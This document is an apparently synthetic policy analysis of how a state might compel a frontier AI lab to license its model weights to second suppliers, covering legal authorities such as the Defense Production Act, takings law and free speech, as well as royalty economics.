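# Compulsory licensing and mandated second sources for frontier AI

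## What a state would order a lab to share, and with whom

A compulsory license is state permission to use someone's technology without the owner's consent, usually for a fee. Compulsory licensing has mostly applied to patents. A second source is another supplier able to deliver the same product or an accepted equivalent, and armed forces have often paid for one so that problems at a single factory would not delay a weapon. Both ideas could be applied to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies make these models, and many other organizations rely on them. Could a state require one of those companies to license its models, or the knowledge behind them, so that supply does not depend on it alone, and what would follow if it did?

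Suppose lab A makes a model M and is the only company that sells access to it. Hospitals use M to draft letters and check prescriptions, and ministries use it to sort applications. Their staff have tested M for these jobs and written software around it. The state orders A to let two other companies, B and C, supply M as well. A is the licensor, B and C are the licensees, and the fee they pay A is the royalty.

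Only a state with power over A can issue the order, and the leading labs are American. When Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in 2026, ORF Middle East pointed out that no foreign institution could compel a private American company to grant the access foreign regulators wanted. A hospital in Lyon that depends on M would therefore be relying on an order from Washington.

A compulsory license requires a lab to let others supply its technology. In most American debate about AI, however, "licensing" means that a lab needs the state's permission to train or release a model. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) described such a system, in which developers register with a government body and follow its rules during training and deployment. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reported on a draft bill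 under which a new federal department would issue credentials for work on "advanced" AI.

"Compulsory licensing" can also refer to training data, where authors and publishers would have to license their work to AI labs. In December 2025 an Indian government department proposed what the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2025) describes as a mandatory blanket license, which would let AI developers train on any copyrighted work they had lawful access to, with no opt-out for rightsholders. Plagiarism Today's *Is Compulsory Licensing for AI the Future?* reports that a study for the European Parliament also recommended a compulsory scheme.

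### What B would need in order to supply M

A state would first order a lab to share a model's weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the trained model. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Insurance Journal (2026) calls the weights "a valuable file of numbers". The file can fit on an ordinary external drive. *Kimi K3*, the Chinese lab Moonshot AI's description of its model of the same name, gives a total of 2.8 trillion learned numbers, or parameters, and the download takes up about 1.56 terabytes. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download the weights, while A keeps the weights of M secret.

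With that file, B can answer the hospital's requests using the exact model the hospital tested. B can also fine-tune M, which means training it further to change its behavior, even if B's license doesn't allow this. B cannot learn from the file how A made M, because the file doesn't include the training data or the failed attempts.

An order to share model weights differs from a compulsory patent license because the weights are secret. Patent offices publish inventions, so a patent licensee lacks only protection from a lawsuit. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that copyright probably does not cover weights, since they are likely functional artifacts and may have no human author. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) leans the same way and adds that there is no settled precedent.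 If so, B cannot supply M mainly because it does not have the weights file, and the core of any order is a duty on A to hand it over. A could not then count on copyright to control what B did with the file, so any limits would have to come from the order itself, or from contract and trade-secret law.

B also needs chips, which no order to A provides. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on linked systems of 64 or more AI chips, according to the cloud company Hyperstack. *Multi-GPU MoE Inference with Adaptive Expert Offloading* (2026) notes that hardware demands lead many users to reach open-weight models only through commercial hosts, companies that run models on their own servers and sell access to them. So a state that gave the weights of M straight to the hospitals would help few of them. B has to be a company with enough free chips to take over A's customers.

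The lab would also have to share its serving software, which spreads the model over the chips and feeds it requests. Many large models are mixtures of experts, meaning they consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and each piece of text passes through only a few. *Mixture-of-Experts Serving* (2026) describes how this works for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model. The stage that writes the answer runs on 320 chips. Each of the model's 256 experts has its own chip, and the other 64 chips hold spare copies of the busiest experts. Because demand shifts, the system recalculates the placement about every ten minutes. A company that placed the experts badly would still produce correct answers, but slowly and at a higher cost.

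Software that suits one model may also fail to suit the next. Kimi K3 has a new internal design that conflicts with a standard way of saving computation, in which the server stores its work on a text's opening and reuses it for later requests that begin the same way. Hyperstack reports that Moonshot wrote a replacement and contributed it to vLLM, a free serving program. Moonshot wanted outsiders to run its model, but a lab under compulsion does not. If the state ordered A to share only the weights, A could comply in full and still leave B with months of engineering.

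A uses two kinds of safeguards to limit harmful use of M. It trains some into M, so B receives them with the file. The others are filters and monitoring that A runs on its own servers. B will have no such filters or monitoring unless the order covers A's or B builds its own.

The last component is know-how, the unpatented knowledge needed to make or run something well, such as training methods, serving techniques and staff experience. B can run M with a modest amount of it but needs a great deal to make M's successor. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, so it is hard to transfer by court order.

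### Six orders, from mild to strong

A state need not demand all of this. The six possible orders range from a duty on buyers alone to a requirement that A train its own competitor. The table shows how each would fare against five ways that dependence on A can go wrong, assuming that the backup supplier has chips ready.

| Order | Outage at A | A goes bankrupt | A refuses to serve | High prices | A pulls far ahead |
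|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Buyers must use several independent developers | guards | guards | guards | partly | no |
| 2. M must run at several hosts | guards | partly | no | little | no |
| 3. A sealed copy of M sits in escrow | long outages only | guards | if the release terms cover it | no | no |
| 4. B may run the weights | guards | guards | guards | depends on the royalty | no |
| 5. B may also modify M | guards | guards | guards | depends on the royalty | for a while |
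| 6. A must teach B to train successors | guards | guards | guards | in time | partly |

Under the several-developers rule, A shares nothing. The hospital keeps a contract with another lab and switches to that lab's model when M fails. It has to redo its tests and software for the new model, ideally before the emergency. The rule has little downside where rival models are about as good as M, but it doesn't protect tasks that only M can do. The US government moved in this direction in 2026.

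Running M at several hosts keeps the model identical and removes the switching problem. Cloud companies already run several labs' models on commercial terms, so this order would mostly require what they already do voluntarily. It protects well against a fire or a software failure at one company. But A still holds the contracts, so it can withdraw M from every host on the same day or raise its fee at all of them.

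Every rung of the ladder also has a gap, because the state itself may cut off supply. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them away from the public. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) cites the research firm Gartner's judgment that no government had previously blocked a model customers were already using. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as the "kill switch" that Europeans had feared. A ban on the model binds an American B as much as an American A, however generous B's license, so only a supplier outside that government's reach would help.

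With escrow, a neutral third party keeps a sealed copy of M and releases it to B if A fails. This is the least demanding order that ends A's sole control of the weights, and it best suits bankruptcy, which is a clear event with some warning. It does little for an outage of a few hours, because B has to load the file, set up the software and find the chips. Someone also has to pay for any chips kept on standby. Each time A updates M, the sealed copy falls further behind the version the hospital uses. If the serving code and the filters are not in escrow with the weights, B will find out only when A has failed.

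A license to run the weights lets B start serving customers immediately. Customers can move between A and B without changing models, so a ministry is harmed much less if A refuses to serve it. But B can only sell M as A left it. If someone finds a way around M's trained safeguards, or M's knowledge goes out of date, B must wait for A to update the model. If A releases a much better model that only it offers, the ministries will depend on A again.

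The right to modify M removes part of this weakness. B can repair faults, fine-tune M for hospital work and keep it useful after A has dropped it. But B's version of M slowly becomes a different product from A's, and B can weaken the trained safeguards, intentionally or accidentally. None of this gives B the means to build a new frontier model, so A regains its lead within a generation or two of models.

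Only an order to teach addresses that lead directly. Defense buyers have a version of it, the leader-follower contract, under which the original maker teaches a second maker to produce its design. This is also the order A could most easily obey badly, because an inspector can check whether a file arrived and runs but will struggle to tell whether A taught poorly or B learned slowly. Even if A teaches well, B still needs the money and chips for a frontier training run.

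One proposal for forced release falls outside the ladder. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) would make labs publish, after a delay, models capped at a small fraction of the size of their frontier models, with compliance tied to existing rules such as US export control law. The small models are meant for safety oversight, on the premise that findings carry over between model sizes, and a hospital could not use one in place of M.

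### The terms the state would have to fix

Depending on its terms, the same order could do lab A no harm or ruin it. The closest thing to a worked template is García's proposal in ProMarket for licensing training data. The license would start only after a content owner has dealt exclusively with one AI firm for a limited time, say six months. The owner could then not refuse any qualified applicant. The law would set a rate slightly worse than the two sides would reach in a working market, to give them a reason to strike their own deal first.

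A six-month delay has a different effect for M than for a newspaper archive. Axios reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese labs were roughly six months behind American ones. If that gap holds, B would receive M at about the time a comparable Chinese model appeared, quite possibly with open weights. Starting the license earlier would make it more valuable to B and correspondingly more damaging to A.

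The state must next decide who qualifies for a license. For A, a cloud company with no frontier model of its own is a safer licensee than a rival lab, which could study M to improve its own models. But the rival may be better at running M. The state must also consider security, and could use Smith's list for a permission system: limits on who can reach the model, programs against insider threats, and hardware protection for the weights.

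The royalty determines whether the order can lower prices or only protect continuity of supply. Suppose A charges $10 for some quantity of M's output and B can produce the same quantity for $4. With a royalty of $6, B must also charge $10 to cover its costs, so the hospital gains a second supplier but pays the same price. With a royalty of $2, B can charge $6, and A must cut its price or lose customers. A lower royalty also repays less of what A spent on training M. The Indian proposal on training data would charge a fixed percentage of AI revenue, which is simple to state but awkward to apply when a licensee sells M bundled with other products.

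Permitted uses are hard to define. B might be allowed to serve only hospitals and ministries, or the whole market. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, needs its own rule because it would let B build a competitor to M without modifying M. Developers already have to define permitted uses in private licenses. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* found that 17.8 percent of the models it examined had custom licenses with acceptable-use rules, which suggests that developers doubt whether standard open-source terms suffice.

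An order that covers only M loses most of its value when A releases a successor, so the state has to say whether B's right extends to new versions and how soon B receives them. It must also say when the right ends and what happens then. B can stop selling M on a set date and delete the file, but it would be hard to prove that no copy remains.

The hospital also needs to know in advance whom it can sue if M, running at B, gives a dangerous answer about a drug dose. The fault may lie in A's training, B's filters or a change B made. Neither A nor B will want to be liable, since A can no longer monitor the copy and B did not make the model.

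### How close any state has come

As of early December 2026, no state is known to have ordered a frontier lab to license its weights to another company. The United States has come closest to using the legal tools for such an order, through the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* explains that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on the act to make developers report who owned and possessed the weights of certain powerful models. The order, which President Trump has since repealed, did not require developers to share the weights. The act came up again in February 2026, when the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum over the government's own use of its models (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s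 Anthropic ultimatum*, Associated Press).

Policy since then has mostly concerned holding models back. An executive order of June 2 disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The export controls on Anthropic followed ten days later, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government now approves frontier releases in practice. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) noted that the administration had still not published the framework behind this. On November 19, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced an outline of the bipartisan SAFE AI Act. The bill would add safety frameworks, incident reports and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, but the announcement mentions no duty to share a model with a second supplier.

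## The laws that could compel a license

No American statute mentions a compulsory license for model weights. Antitrust courts can order a company to share, but generally only after finding that it broke the law. A president who wanted a lab to share its model with another company without such a finding would have to rely on a law that Congress wrote for something else, or ask Congress for a new one. The Defense Production Act comes closest to giving the president a general power to compel sharing.

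### The Defense Production Act

Most of the Defense Production Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them. They were due to end on September 30, 2026, but a clause in a stopgap spending law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), extended them to December 11. The Senate passed that law 90–6 and the House 370–48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). In October, President Trump announced that he would invoke the Act to spend $150 million on gasoline and diesel production, CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports. As of early December, these powers are still in force but will lapse within days unless Congress extends them again.

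The proposed long-term renewal would make an order to share M harder to issue. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill, approved 41–0 in committee, that would extend the Act to September 2031 and limit its compulsion powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Davidson's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposes adding the same bill to the annual defense bill. A ministry's dependence on one lab would not be enough for an order unless the president first declared an emergency, which presidents often do.

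The compulsion powers are in Title I. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes two of them in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*. A priority order puts the government at the front of the queue for a product a company already sells. The Pentagon uses these orders routinely, and they would help a federal agency get answers from M during a shortage, but they would not create a second supplier. Title I also lets the president require a company to accept and perform a contract, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on conditions he chooses. An order to share M would have to rest on this broader language.

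Courts have hardly tested the allocation power. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, found that presidents have barely used it since the Korean War. In April 2020, the federal emergency agency FEMA used it to hold masks and gloves for domestic buyers. Those were physical goods that their owners were already selling. Title II of the original Act was better suited to taking a file because it let the president requisition property, but Congress let that title lapse in 1953.

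A Commerce Department regulation, 15 CFR 700.13(c), lets companies refuse an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", or one from a buyer who will not meet their regular terms of sale. They may also refuse orders for an item that they make only for their own use and have not sold for two years (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019). That ground fits weights closely, and a lab that has only ever sold M's answers could rely on it. A lab that had licensed the weights to a cloud company within those two years would have a weaker case, because it must accept orders up to the share it sold. The regulation also lets A refuse a private buyer that makes the item itself, which might exclude a rival lab.

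But these protections apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so the department could remove them. A would then have to argue that the Act itself does not grant the power to compel it. Baker notes that several agencies think it does, and think companies must accept contracts for things they do not ordinarily make. He argues that Congress would have to grant such a power clearly, and has not. The major questions doctrine, under which courts distrust claims of vast power based on vague text, supports his argument. The Supreme Court recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of the administration's emergency tariffs.

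An order meant to help hospitals would have to meet one more condition. Before the president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must find that it is "scarce and critical" and that the government cannot otherwise meet defense needs without seriously disrupting that market. A can copy the weights for almost nothing, so it is odd to call them scarce. The capacity to serve M fits that description better, which favors an order about hosting.

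| Order | What the government could argue | What lab A could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers must use several developers | Agencies can do this through their own purchasing | Title I gives little hold over private buyers |
| M must run at several hosts | A already sells M as a service, and the president may allocate services | He must first find scarcity in the civilian market |
| A sealed copy sits in escrow | This is a compelled contract for storage and release | A has never offered such a service |
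| B may run the weights | The Act's definition of "materials" includes some technical information | A makes the file only for its own use |
| B may also modify M | The president sets the conditions of an allocation | Title I does not mention intellectual property |
| A must teach B | The Act counts development of critical technology as a service | Teaching a rival is new work that A does for nobody |

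Much therefore depends on what counts as the same product. Lawyers argued about this after the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum in February, demanding its model Claude without contractual bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The government could say that the weights and abilities were unchanged and that it only wanted different terms of sale. Anthropic could say that the limits were part of the service and that it sold Claude to nobody without them. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation language somewhat favors the government, but he agrees with the lawyer Charlie Bullock that neither side is certain to win.

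The government's argument does not transfer well to weights. A customer with access to M can query it, whereas a company with the weights can supply M to others, so it is hard to call access and weights the same product on different terms. An order to add a host to the several A already uses would require something much closer to what A sells today.

Forced retraining is even harder to defend, because a model that A has retrained to drop its safeguards looks like something new. Rozenshtein compares it with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request, reasoning that Congress had chosen not to grant the power. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which only fills procedural gaps, so the government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act. An order to teach B has a similar weakness,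 since A would have to create new courses and documents.

Willful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. Rozenshtein therefore expects a company to comply under protest and ask a court for an emergency order within days. This makes sense for an order about access to Claude, because the company can restore its limits if it wins later. But if the order is for weights, a court victory for A a year later cannot make the file secret again once B has it, so the emergency hearing would probably decide the matter.

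The Act could also support a second source without compulsion. Under Title III the president can offer loans, subsidies and purchase commitments, so the government could help pay for B's chips, or pay A to teach B. LawAI also points to section 708, which gives companies an antitrust defense for carrying out voluntary agreements the president has approved. Labs could use such an agreement to serve one another's customers during an outage.

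### Patent licenses without the patent owner's consent

Patent law explicitly lets the government allow one company to use another's technology. Under section 1498 of title 28 of the US Code, the government or a contractor acting for it can use a patented invention without the owner's permission. The owner can sue for "reasonable and entire compensation" but cannot stop the use. During the anthrax attacks of 2001, the health secretary threatened to buy generic copies of Bayer's antibiotic Cipro, and Bayer cut its price to the government by almost half. Section 1498 would cover a veterans' hospital but not a private hospital buying for its own patients.

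Other statutes allow licenses for private users, but only under narrow conditions. Section 153 of the Atomic Energy Act allows compulsory licenses on patents of primary importance to atomic energy, but only where the inventor applied before September 1979, so it now covers almost no patents. Section 308 of the Clean Air Act lets a court order a license when a company needs a patent to meet certain emission limits and has no reasonable alternative, and when the lack of a license may substantially reduce competition. A statute for models could use similar tests. The hospital would have to show that it needs M and that no rival model would meet that need, and the government would have to show that A's control of M harms competition.

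Abroad, the main rules are in Article 31 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. The applicant must normally seek a voluntary license first, though a state may waive this step in an emergency or for public non-commercial use. The license must be non-exclusive, mainly serve the home market and end when the reason for it ends. The owner must receive "adequate remuneration" and a right of review. The European Union added a crisis regime at the end of 2025. It lets the European Commission grant a license valid across the Union as a last resort, once the Union has activated one of the listed crisis procedures. The regime covers patents, utility models and the certificates that extend some patents.

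None of these laws would get M to B, because they compel licenses to published inventions and M's weights are secret. A may hold patents on training or serving methods, and a license would let B use those methods. But A produced the weights by running such methods on its own data, and no patent application contains them. A probably could not patent the weights anyway, since American courts reject patents on abstract ideas and India's Patents Act excludes algorithms. Section 1498 also covers copyright, so the government could copy M for its own use and pay damages even if courts decided that copyright protects weights, but it would still need someone to give it the file.

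### Taking a secret and paying for it

Weights fit the definition of a trade secret because they are valuable to A as long as competitors lack them, and A works to keep them secret. A federal official who passes a company's secrets to outsiders without legal authority commits a crime. So even if the government already held M for safety testing, it could not share the weights with B on its own initiative. If Congress authorized the transfer, the Fifth Amendment would still require just compensation if the order amounted to a taking of private property.

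The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Companies that wanted to sell a pesticide had to send safety data to the Environmental Protection Agency, and the pesticide law let the agency rely on one company's data when it considered a rival's application. Monsanto called this a taking of its trade secrets. The Supreme Court agreed that a trade secret can be property, but held that whether there was a taking depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted each set of data. Between 1972 and 1978 the law promised confidentiality and exclusive use for data that a company marked as secret, so breaking that promise could be a taking. After September 1978 the law stated that rivals could benefit from the data. Monsanto submitted data on those terms in return for permission to sell, so it had no claim for that data.

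A's claim to payment would depend heavily on the date of the law. A trained its existing models with no sharing rule in place, so it would have a strong claim for those. If Congress made sharing a condition of releasing future models, the government could argue that A accepted the bargain, as Monsanto did. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) limits that argument. The Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that growers must pay for with part of their crop, and it distinguished Monsanto's case by observing that "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." Stressing the dangers of frontier models would strengthen the government's comparison to pesticides, but those dangers would also be a reason not to give B a model.

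The Court also refused Monsanto's request to block the scheme, because the company could sue for money afterwards. A takings claim would therefore get A paid but would not keep the file from B.

It is harder to say how much A would get. The pesticide law is one of the few with a regular procedure for setting the payment. The maker of a new active ingredient has ten years of exclusive use of its data. Once that period ends, and until fifteen years after the data was submitted, a later applicant may rely on the data if it offers to pay. If the companies cannot agree on an amount, either can demand binding arbitration, and courts can overturn the award only for fraud or similar misconduct. The statute has no formula for the award. In an early dispute between Stauffer Chemical and PPG Industries, the panel awarded a share of the testing costs plus a royalty on sales, to reflect the value of entering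 the market sooner.

The choice between cost and value would matter even more for weights. In an invented example, A spent $900 million on the training run that produced M and $600 million on runs that failed. If A, B and C split the cost of the successful run equally, B owes $300 million. If they also split the cost of the failed runs, without which M would not exist, B owes $500 million. A payment based on value would instead cover the profit A loses. A charges $10 for a unit that costs $4 to serve, so it earns $6 on each, and it expects to sell 400 million units before a better model replaces M. If B and C together take half of those sales, A loses $1.2 billion, so each licensee owes $600 million.

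A royalty would have to be $6 per unit to cover the last figure. At that rate, as in the earlier example, B has to charge as much as A does. An order that fully compensates A therefore protects continuity but doesn't lower the price. The state could set the royalty at $2 instead, but A could then sue the government for the rest of its loss, and taxpayers would cover what B did not. A court might well choose a lower figure than A's forecast, since forecasts of a model's earnings are guesswork.

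The pesticide scheme survived partly because the later applicant never receives the data, whereas a weights order would hand over the weights. The agency consults its own copy of the data and gives the rival the benefit. A model must run somewhere for the rival to sell access to it, so the nearest equivalent is an order that lets the rival sell the service while the developer's weights stay sealed on machines the rival cannot inspect. Regulators will ask for the same toxicology study for decades, but a model can fall behind within a year, so after ten years of exclusivity there would be nothing worth sharing.

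### Free speech

If weights are speech, the First Amendment might protect A from having to hand them over. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that it probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not the weights. The paper draws on *Bernstein v. Department of State*, a 1990s case about an academic's encryption program. The trial court treated the program as speech, but by the paper's account the appeals court did not extend this to object code, the form of a program that instructs a machine and people do not read. Weights resemble object code in this respect. But *Bernstein* is not binding precedent, and in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) a different appeals court accepted that even machine-readable code can be speech, while allowing the government to regulate what the code does.

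Both *Bernstein* and most of the writing on weights concern limits on publication. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any permission system regardless. A compulsory license would raise the opposite complaint, that the state is forcing A to communicate. The closest precedent is probably *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC*. Congress had required cable companies to carry local television stations, and the companies objected that this interfered with their choice of programs. The Supreme Court treated the rule as content-neutral and upheld it 5–4 in 1997, partly because it preserved a variety of sources. A law requiring A to let B run M would have a similar purpose, and A would not have to endorse anything B said.

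A has a better argument against compelled training. When a lab trains a model to refuse certain requests, it is arguably making editorial choices, and an order to remove the refusals would make the lab express values it rejects. Rozenshtein calls the question unsettled. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court recognized some algorithmic selection of content as protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, that a chatbot's output is speech.

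This gives the government a reason to prefer a license that lets B modify M over an order that A modify it. If B removes a refusal, that is B's choice. A's remaining complaint would be about the use of its name, and the license could require B to sell its version under a different name.

### Rights the government can buy

Government buyers can also get some of this by contract. The Pentagon has long paid for rights in technical data so that it can maintain equipment without its maker. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that the usual rights cover operating, maintaining and installing a system, and training people to use it, but do not normally cover upgrades. This gave original makers a hold over later work. The Army and Air Force ran into trouble with the C-17 and F-22 aircraft, among others, because they lacked the necessary data rights. In August 2025 the Pentagon issued guidance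 on obtaining the rights to use, maintain, repair and upgrade AI systems.

The government's rights depend largely on who paid for development. If it paid for everything, it normally receives unlimited rights. If it shared the cost, it can typically pass the material to other contractors for government work. For commercial software developed with private money, it takes much the same license as any other customer. Labs train frontier models mostly with private money, so M falls in that last group. Suppose the Pentagon pays A to fine-tune M for logistics and negotiates rights in the result. Those rights are of little use unless they cover M itself, because the fine-tuned model is M with some of its numbers changed.

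A defense contract offers protection against a supplier that tries to withdraw. Trope notes that the standard disputes clause obliges a contractor to keep working while a dispute is pending. An agency could also insist on escrow or a second host before it signs. But the supplier can turn the contract down, and private hospitals gain nothing from terms that only the government negotiated.

### What France or India could order

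A French order applies to French patents, companies operating in France and machines in France. France can take a license on a French patent for national defense, and India allows one if, three years after the patent is granted, the public cannot get the invention at a reasonable price. India used this power in 2012 for Bayer's cancer drug Nexavar. The Indian company Natco sold the drug for about 8,800 rupees a month, compared with Bayer's 280,000, and paid a royalty of 6 percent, later 7. Natco already knew how to make the drug, but an Indian B that won a license on all of A's Indian patents would still have no model to sell.

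If A served French customers from a data center near Paris, a French court could order A's local subsidiary to hand over the file, or officers could seize the machines. A could defeat both by keeping the decryption keys in California or by serving France from another country. France's stronger threat is to bar A from its market unless A shares the file. A would then have to decide whether French sales were worth more than its secret. If A left, the attempt to secure M would instead cut off French users, such as a hospital in Lyon. The European Union could make the threat more convincingly because its market is much larger. France has full authority over a lab based there, such as Mistral AI, and could order it to share without involving Washington.

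The United States could respond with trade pressure. In 2007 its trade representative moved Thailand to a list of countries under closer scrutiny, citing compulsory licenses on medicines among other reasons. The United States could also use export controls to forbid A to comply. LawAI says that US export rules treat software and data as "items" and can cover transfers from one foreign country to another. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule controlling the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule, but in June 2026 it applied export controls to Anthropic's models.

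These rules could also complicate an order between two American companies, because showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export. If B were an American company with foreign engineers, it might need a permit before those engineers could work on M. Published software generally falls outside the controls, so the US government would struggle to apply them to an open-weight model that the hospital in Lyon had already downloaded.

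## What economic models predict

Even if a court compensated lab A for M, we would not know whether A would then spend billions on a successor, or whether buyers would pay less in the meantime. Economists have studied both questions with small mathematical models, many from the 1980s. Some explain when a seller or a buyer gains from a second source. Others calculate how much an inventor must earn under a compulsory license to keep inventing. The models mostly concern patents, computer chips or weapons.

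### Why a monopolist might invite a rival

Suppose the tests and software that a hospital needs to use developer A's model, M, cost $2 million and are useless with any other model. Once the hospital has spent the money, A can raise its charges by almost $2 million before the hospital would be better off leaving. The hospital foresees this, so it hesitates to adopt M. A's promise to keep prices low does little to reassure the hospital, because A will later have an incentive to break it.

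Farrell and Gallini (1988) showed in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* that a monopolist can raise its own profit by committing, before anyone buys, to let competitors in later. For example, a developer could sell its model alone at first and license a competitor from the second year. The commitment raises profit only if buyers' setup costs are large, because when they are small the monopolist can typically earn as much without it.

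A hospital can hold A to a price for three years, but it would struggle to write a contract that stops A from slowing its answers or quietly serving a cheaper version of M at busy times. *Licensing to Enhance Demand for New Technologies* (Shepard 1987) models buyers who can contract on price but not on quality. In the model, a single supplier cannot credibly promise quality, but several suppliers can because each loses customers if its quality slips. This raises demand, so licensing can be profitable even if it raises the industry's total costs. Shepard took some of the assumptions from the semiconductor industry. Because B runs the same file as A, the two would compete on speed, reliability and support, but B could not fix weaknesses in M itself.

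Niculescu, Wu and Xu (2017) describe software owners' opening of their core technology to rivals as a form of second-sourcing. A mandate changes the outcome only where owners would not do this voluntarily. In *On the Licensing of Innovations*, Katz and Shapiro (1985) found that firms competing in the same market tend to license minor innovations to each other and keep major ones to themselves. In *How to License Intangible Property*, Katz and Shapiro (1986) concluded that a research lab selling to competing firms typically has too little incentive to spread its invention, because the firms' customers also benefit but are not party to the deal. A frontier model that no rival can match is a major innovation in the 1985 paper's sense, so labs will probably share the models that customers could most easily replace and hold back the ones that make customers dependent.

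### When the buyer arranges the second source

In the defense models, the government decides whether there will be a second producer. *Second Sourcing and the Experience Curve* (Anton and Yao, 1987) models a government that first signs a contract with a developer. The developer's costs fall as it gains experience, and only the developer knows what they are. A second source then bids against the developer for the remaining production, and the government can also buy a different, costlier system. The best contracts lead the developer to reveal its costs, and if these are high, the government credibly cuts production short. For a ministry that uses M, the costlier system would be another lab's model, and the option to buy it puts pressure on A's price even if nobody else ever hosts M.

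Riordan and Sappington (1989), in *Second Sourcing*, find that in their model a second source is "often of limited value" and in many cases leaves society worse off than a single supplier would. A developer invests in a design partly to profit from producing it, so a buyer who plans to give some of the production to another firm should expect a worse design.

How much a developer reduces its investment depends on how much of that investment a successor can use. In *Repeated auctions of incentive contracts, investment, and bidding parity*, Laffont and Tirole modeled a supplier who invests first and a buyer who may then switch to a new supplier, to whom the investment may or may not transfer. They found smaller gains from second-sourcing than one might hope. Model weights transfer almost completely, since the file works the same on the successor's chips, while the experience of the developer's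 serving engineers mostly stays with the developer. An order to share weights would therefore weaken the developer's incentive to train models much more than its incentive to run them well.

Splitting purchases between two existing suppliers can raise prices. Perry and Sákovics (2001), in *Auctions for Split-Award Contracts*, modeled a buyer who auctions a large contract and then a small one among a fixed number of bidders. The winner of the small contract faces less competition and earns a premium. The buyer must pay the same premium on the large contract, because its winner gives up the chance at the small one. This can change if the split attracts or keeps a competitor. In *Dual Sourcing in Repeated Procurement Competitions*, a two-period model with learning and entry costs, splitting the order lowers the buyer's total cost in some cases. A ministry that divides its spending between two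 labs it already uses may therefore pay more to have a backup, while one that brings in a new host has a better chance of paying less.

### The royalty that keeps A training

Under a compulsory license, the state sets the size and duration of the royalty. Tandon (1982), in *Optimal Patents with Compulsory Licensing*, found that the best combination is a low royalty and a patent that never expires. A high royalty shuts out many buyers who would have paid more than the product costs to make. If demand falls linearly as the price rises, doubling the royalty quadruples the loss from these missed sales. Collecting $1 a unit for two years therefore causes half as much loss as collecting $2 a unit for one year.

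That solution needs a product that sells for a long time, but a frontier model may not last much more than a year. In a hypothetical example with new numbers, M costs $2 billion to train and sells for one year. A charges $4 a unit, pays $1 to serve it and sells 1 billion units, so it earns $3 billion before the training cost and $1 billion after it. If the state lets any qualified company run M for a royalty, the licensees compete until the price is $1 plus the royalty, and sales rise to 1.2 billion units.

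A needs a royalty of about $1.67 per unit to recover its $2 billion ($2 billion divided by 1.2 billion units). Buyers then pay $2.67 instead of $4. At a royalty of $0.50, they pay $1.50, but A collects only $600 million and falls $1.4 billion short. The lower price would bring more sales than assumed here, but sales would have to reach 4 billion units for A to break even at $0.50.

Turner and Leiva Bertran (2017) found a similar rule in *Welfare-optimal patent royalties when imitation is costly*. The best royalty either keeps imitators out, which preserves the monopoly, or brings the price to the industry's average cost. M's average cost is $2.67, of which $1 is for serving and $1.67 is for training. It would be $2.92 if licensees also had to spend a total of $300 million to get M running.

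Even $1.67 would be too low if some models fail. If one model in four finds no buyers, revenue from the other three must cover the cost of all four, and the royalty has to be $2.22. A state that set the royalty using only a successful model's accounts would leave out the cost of the failures.

The table varies how long M sells, keeping monthly sales the same.

| Time on sale | What A earns alone, before training cost | Royalty that recovers $2 billion | Price with licensees |
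|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $1.5 billion | $3.33 | $4.33 |
| 9 months | $2.25 billion | $2.22 | $3.22 |
| 12 months | $3 billion | $1.67 | $2.67 |
| 24 months | $6 billion | $0.83 | $1.83 |
| 36 months | $9 billion | $0.56 | $1.56 |

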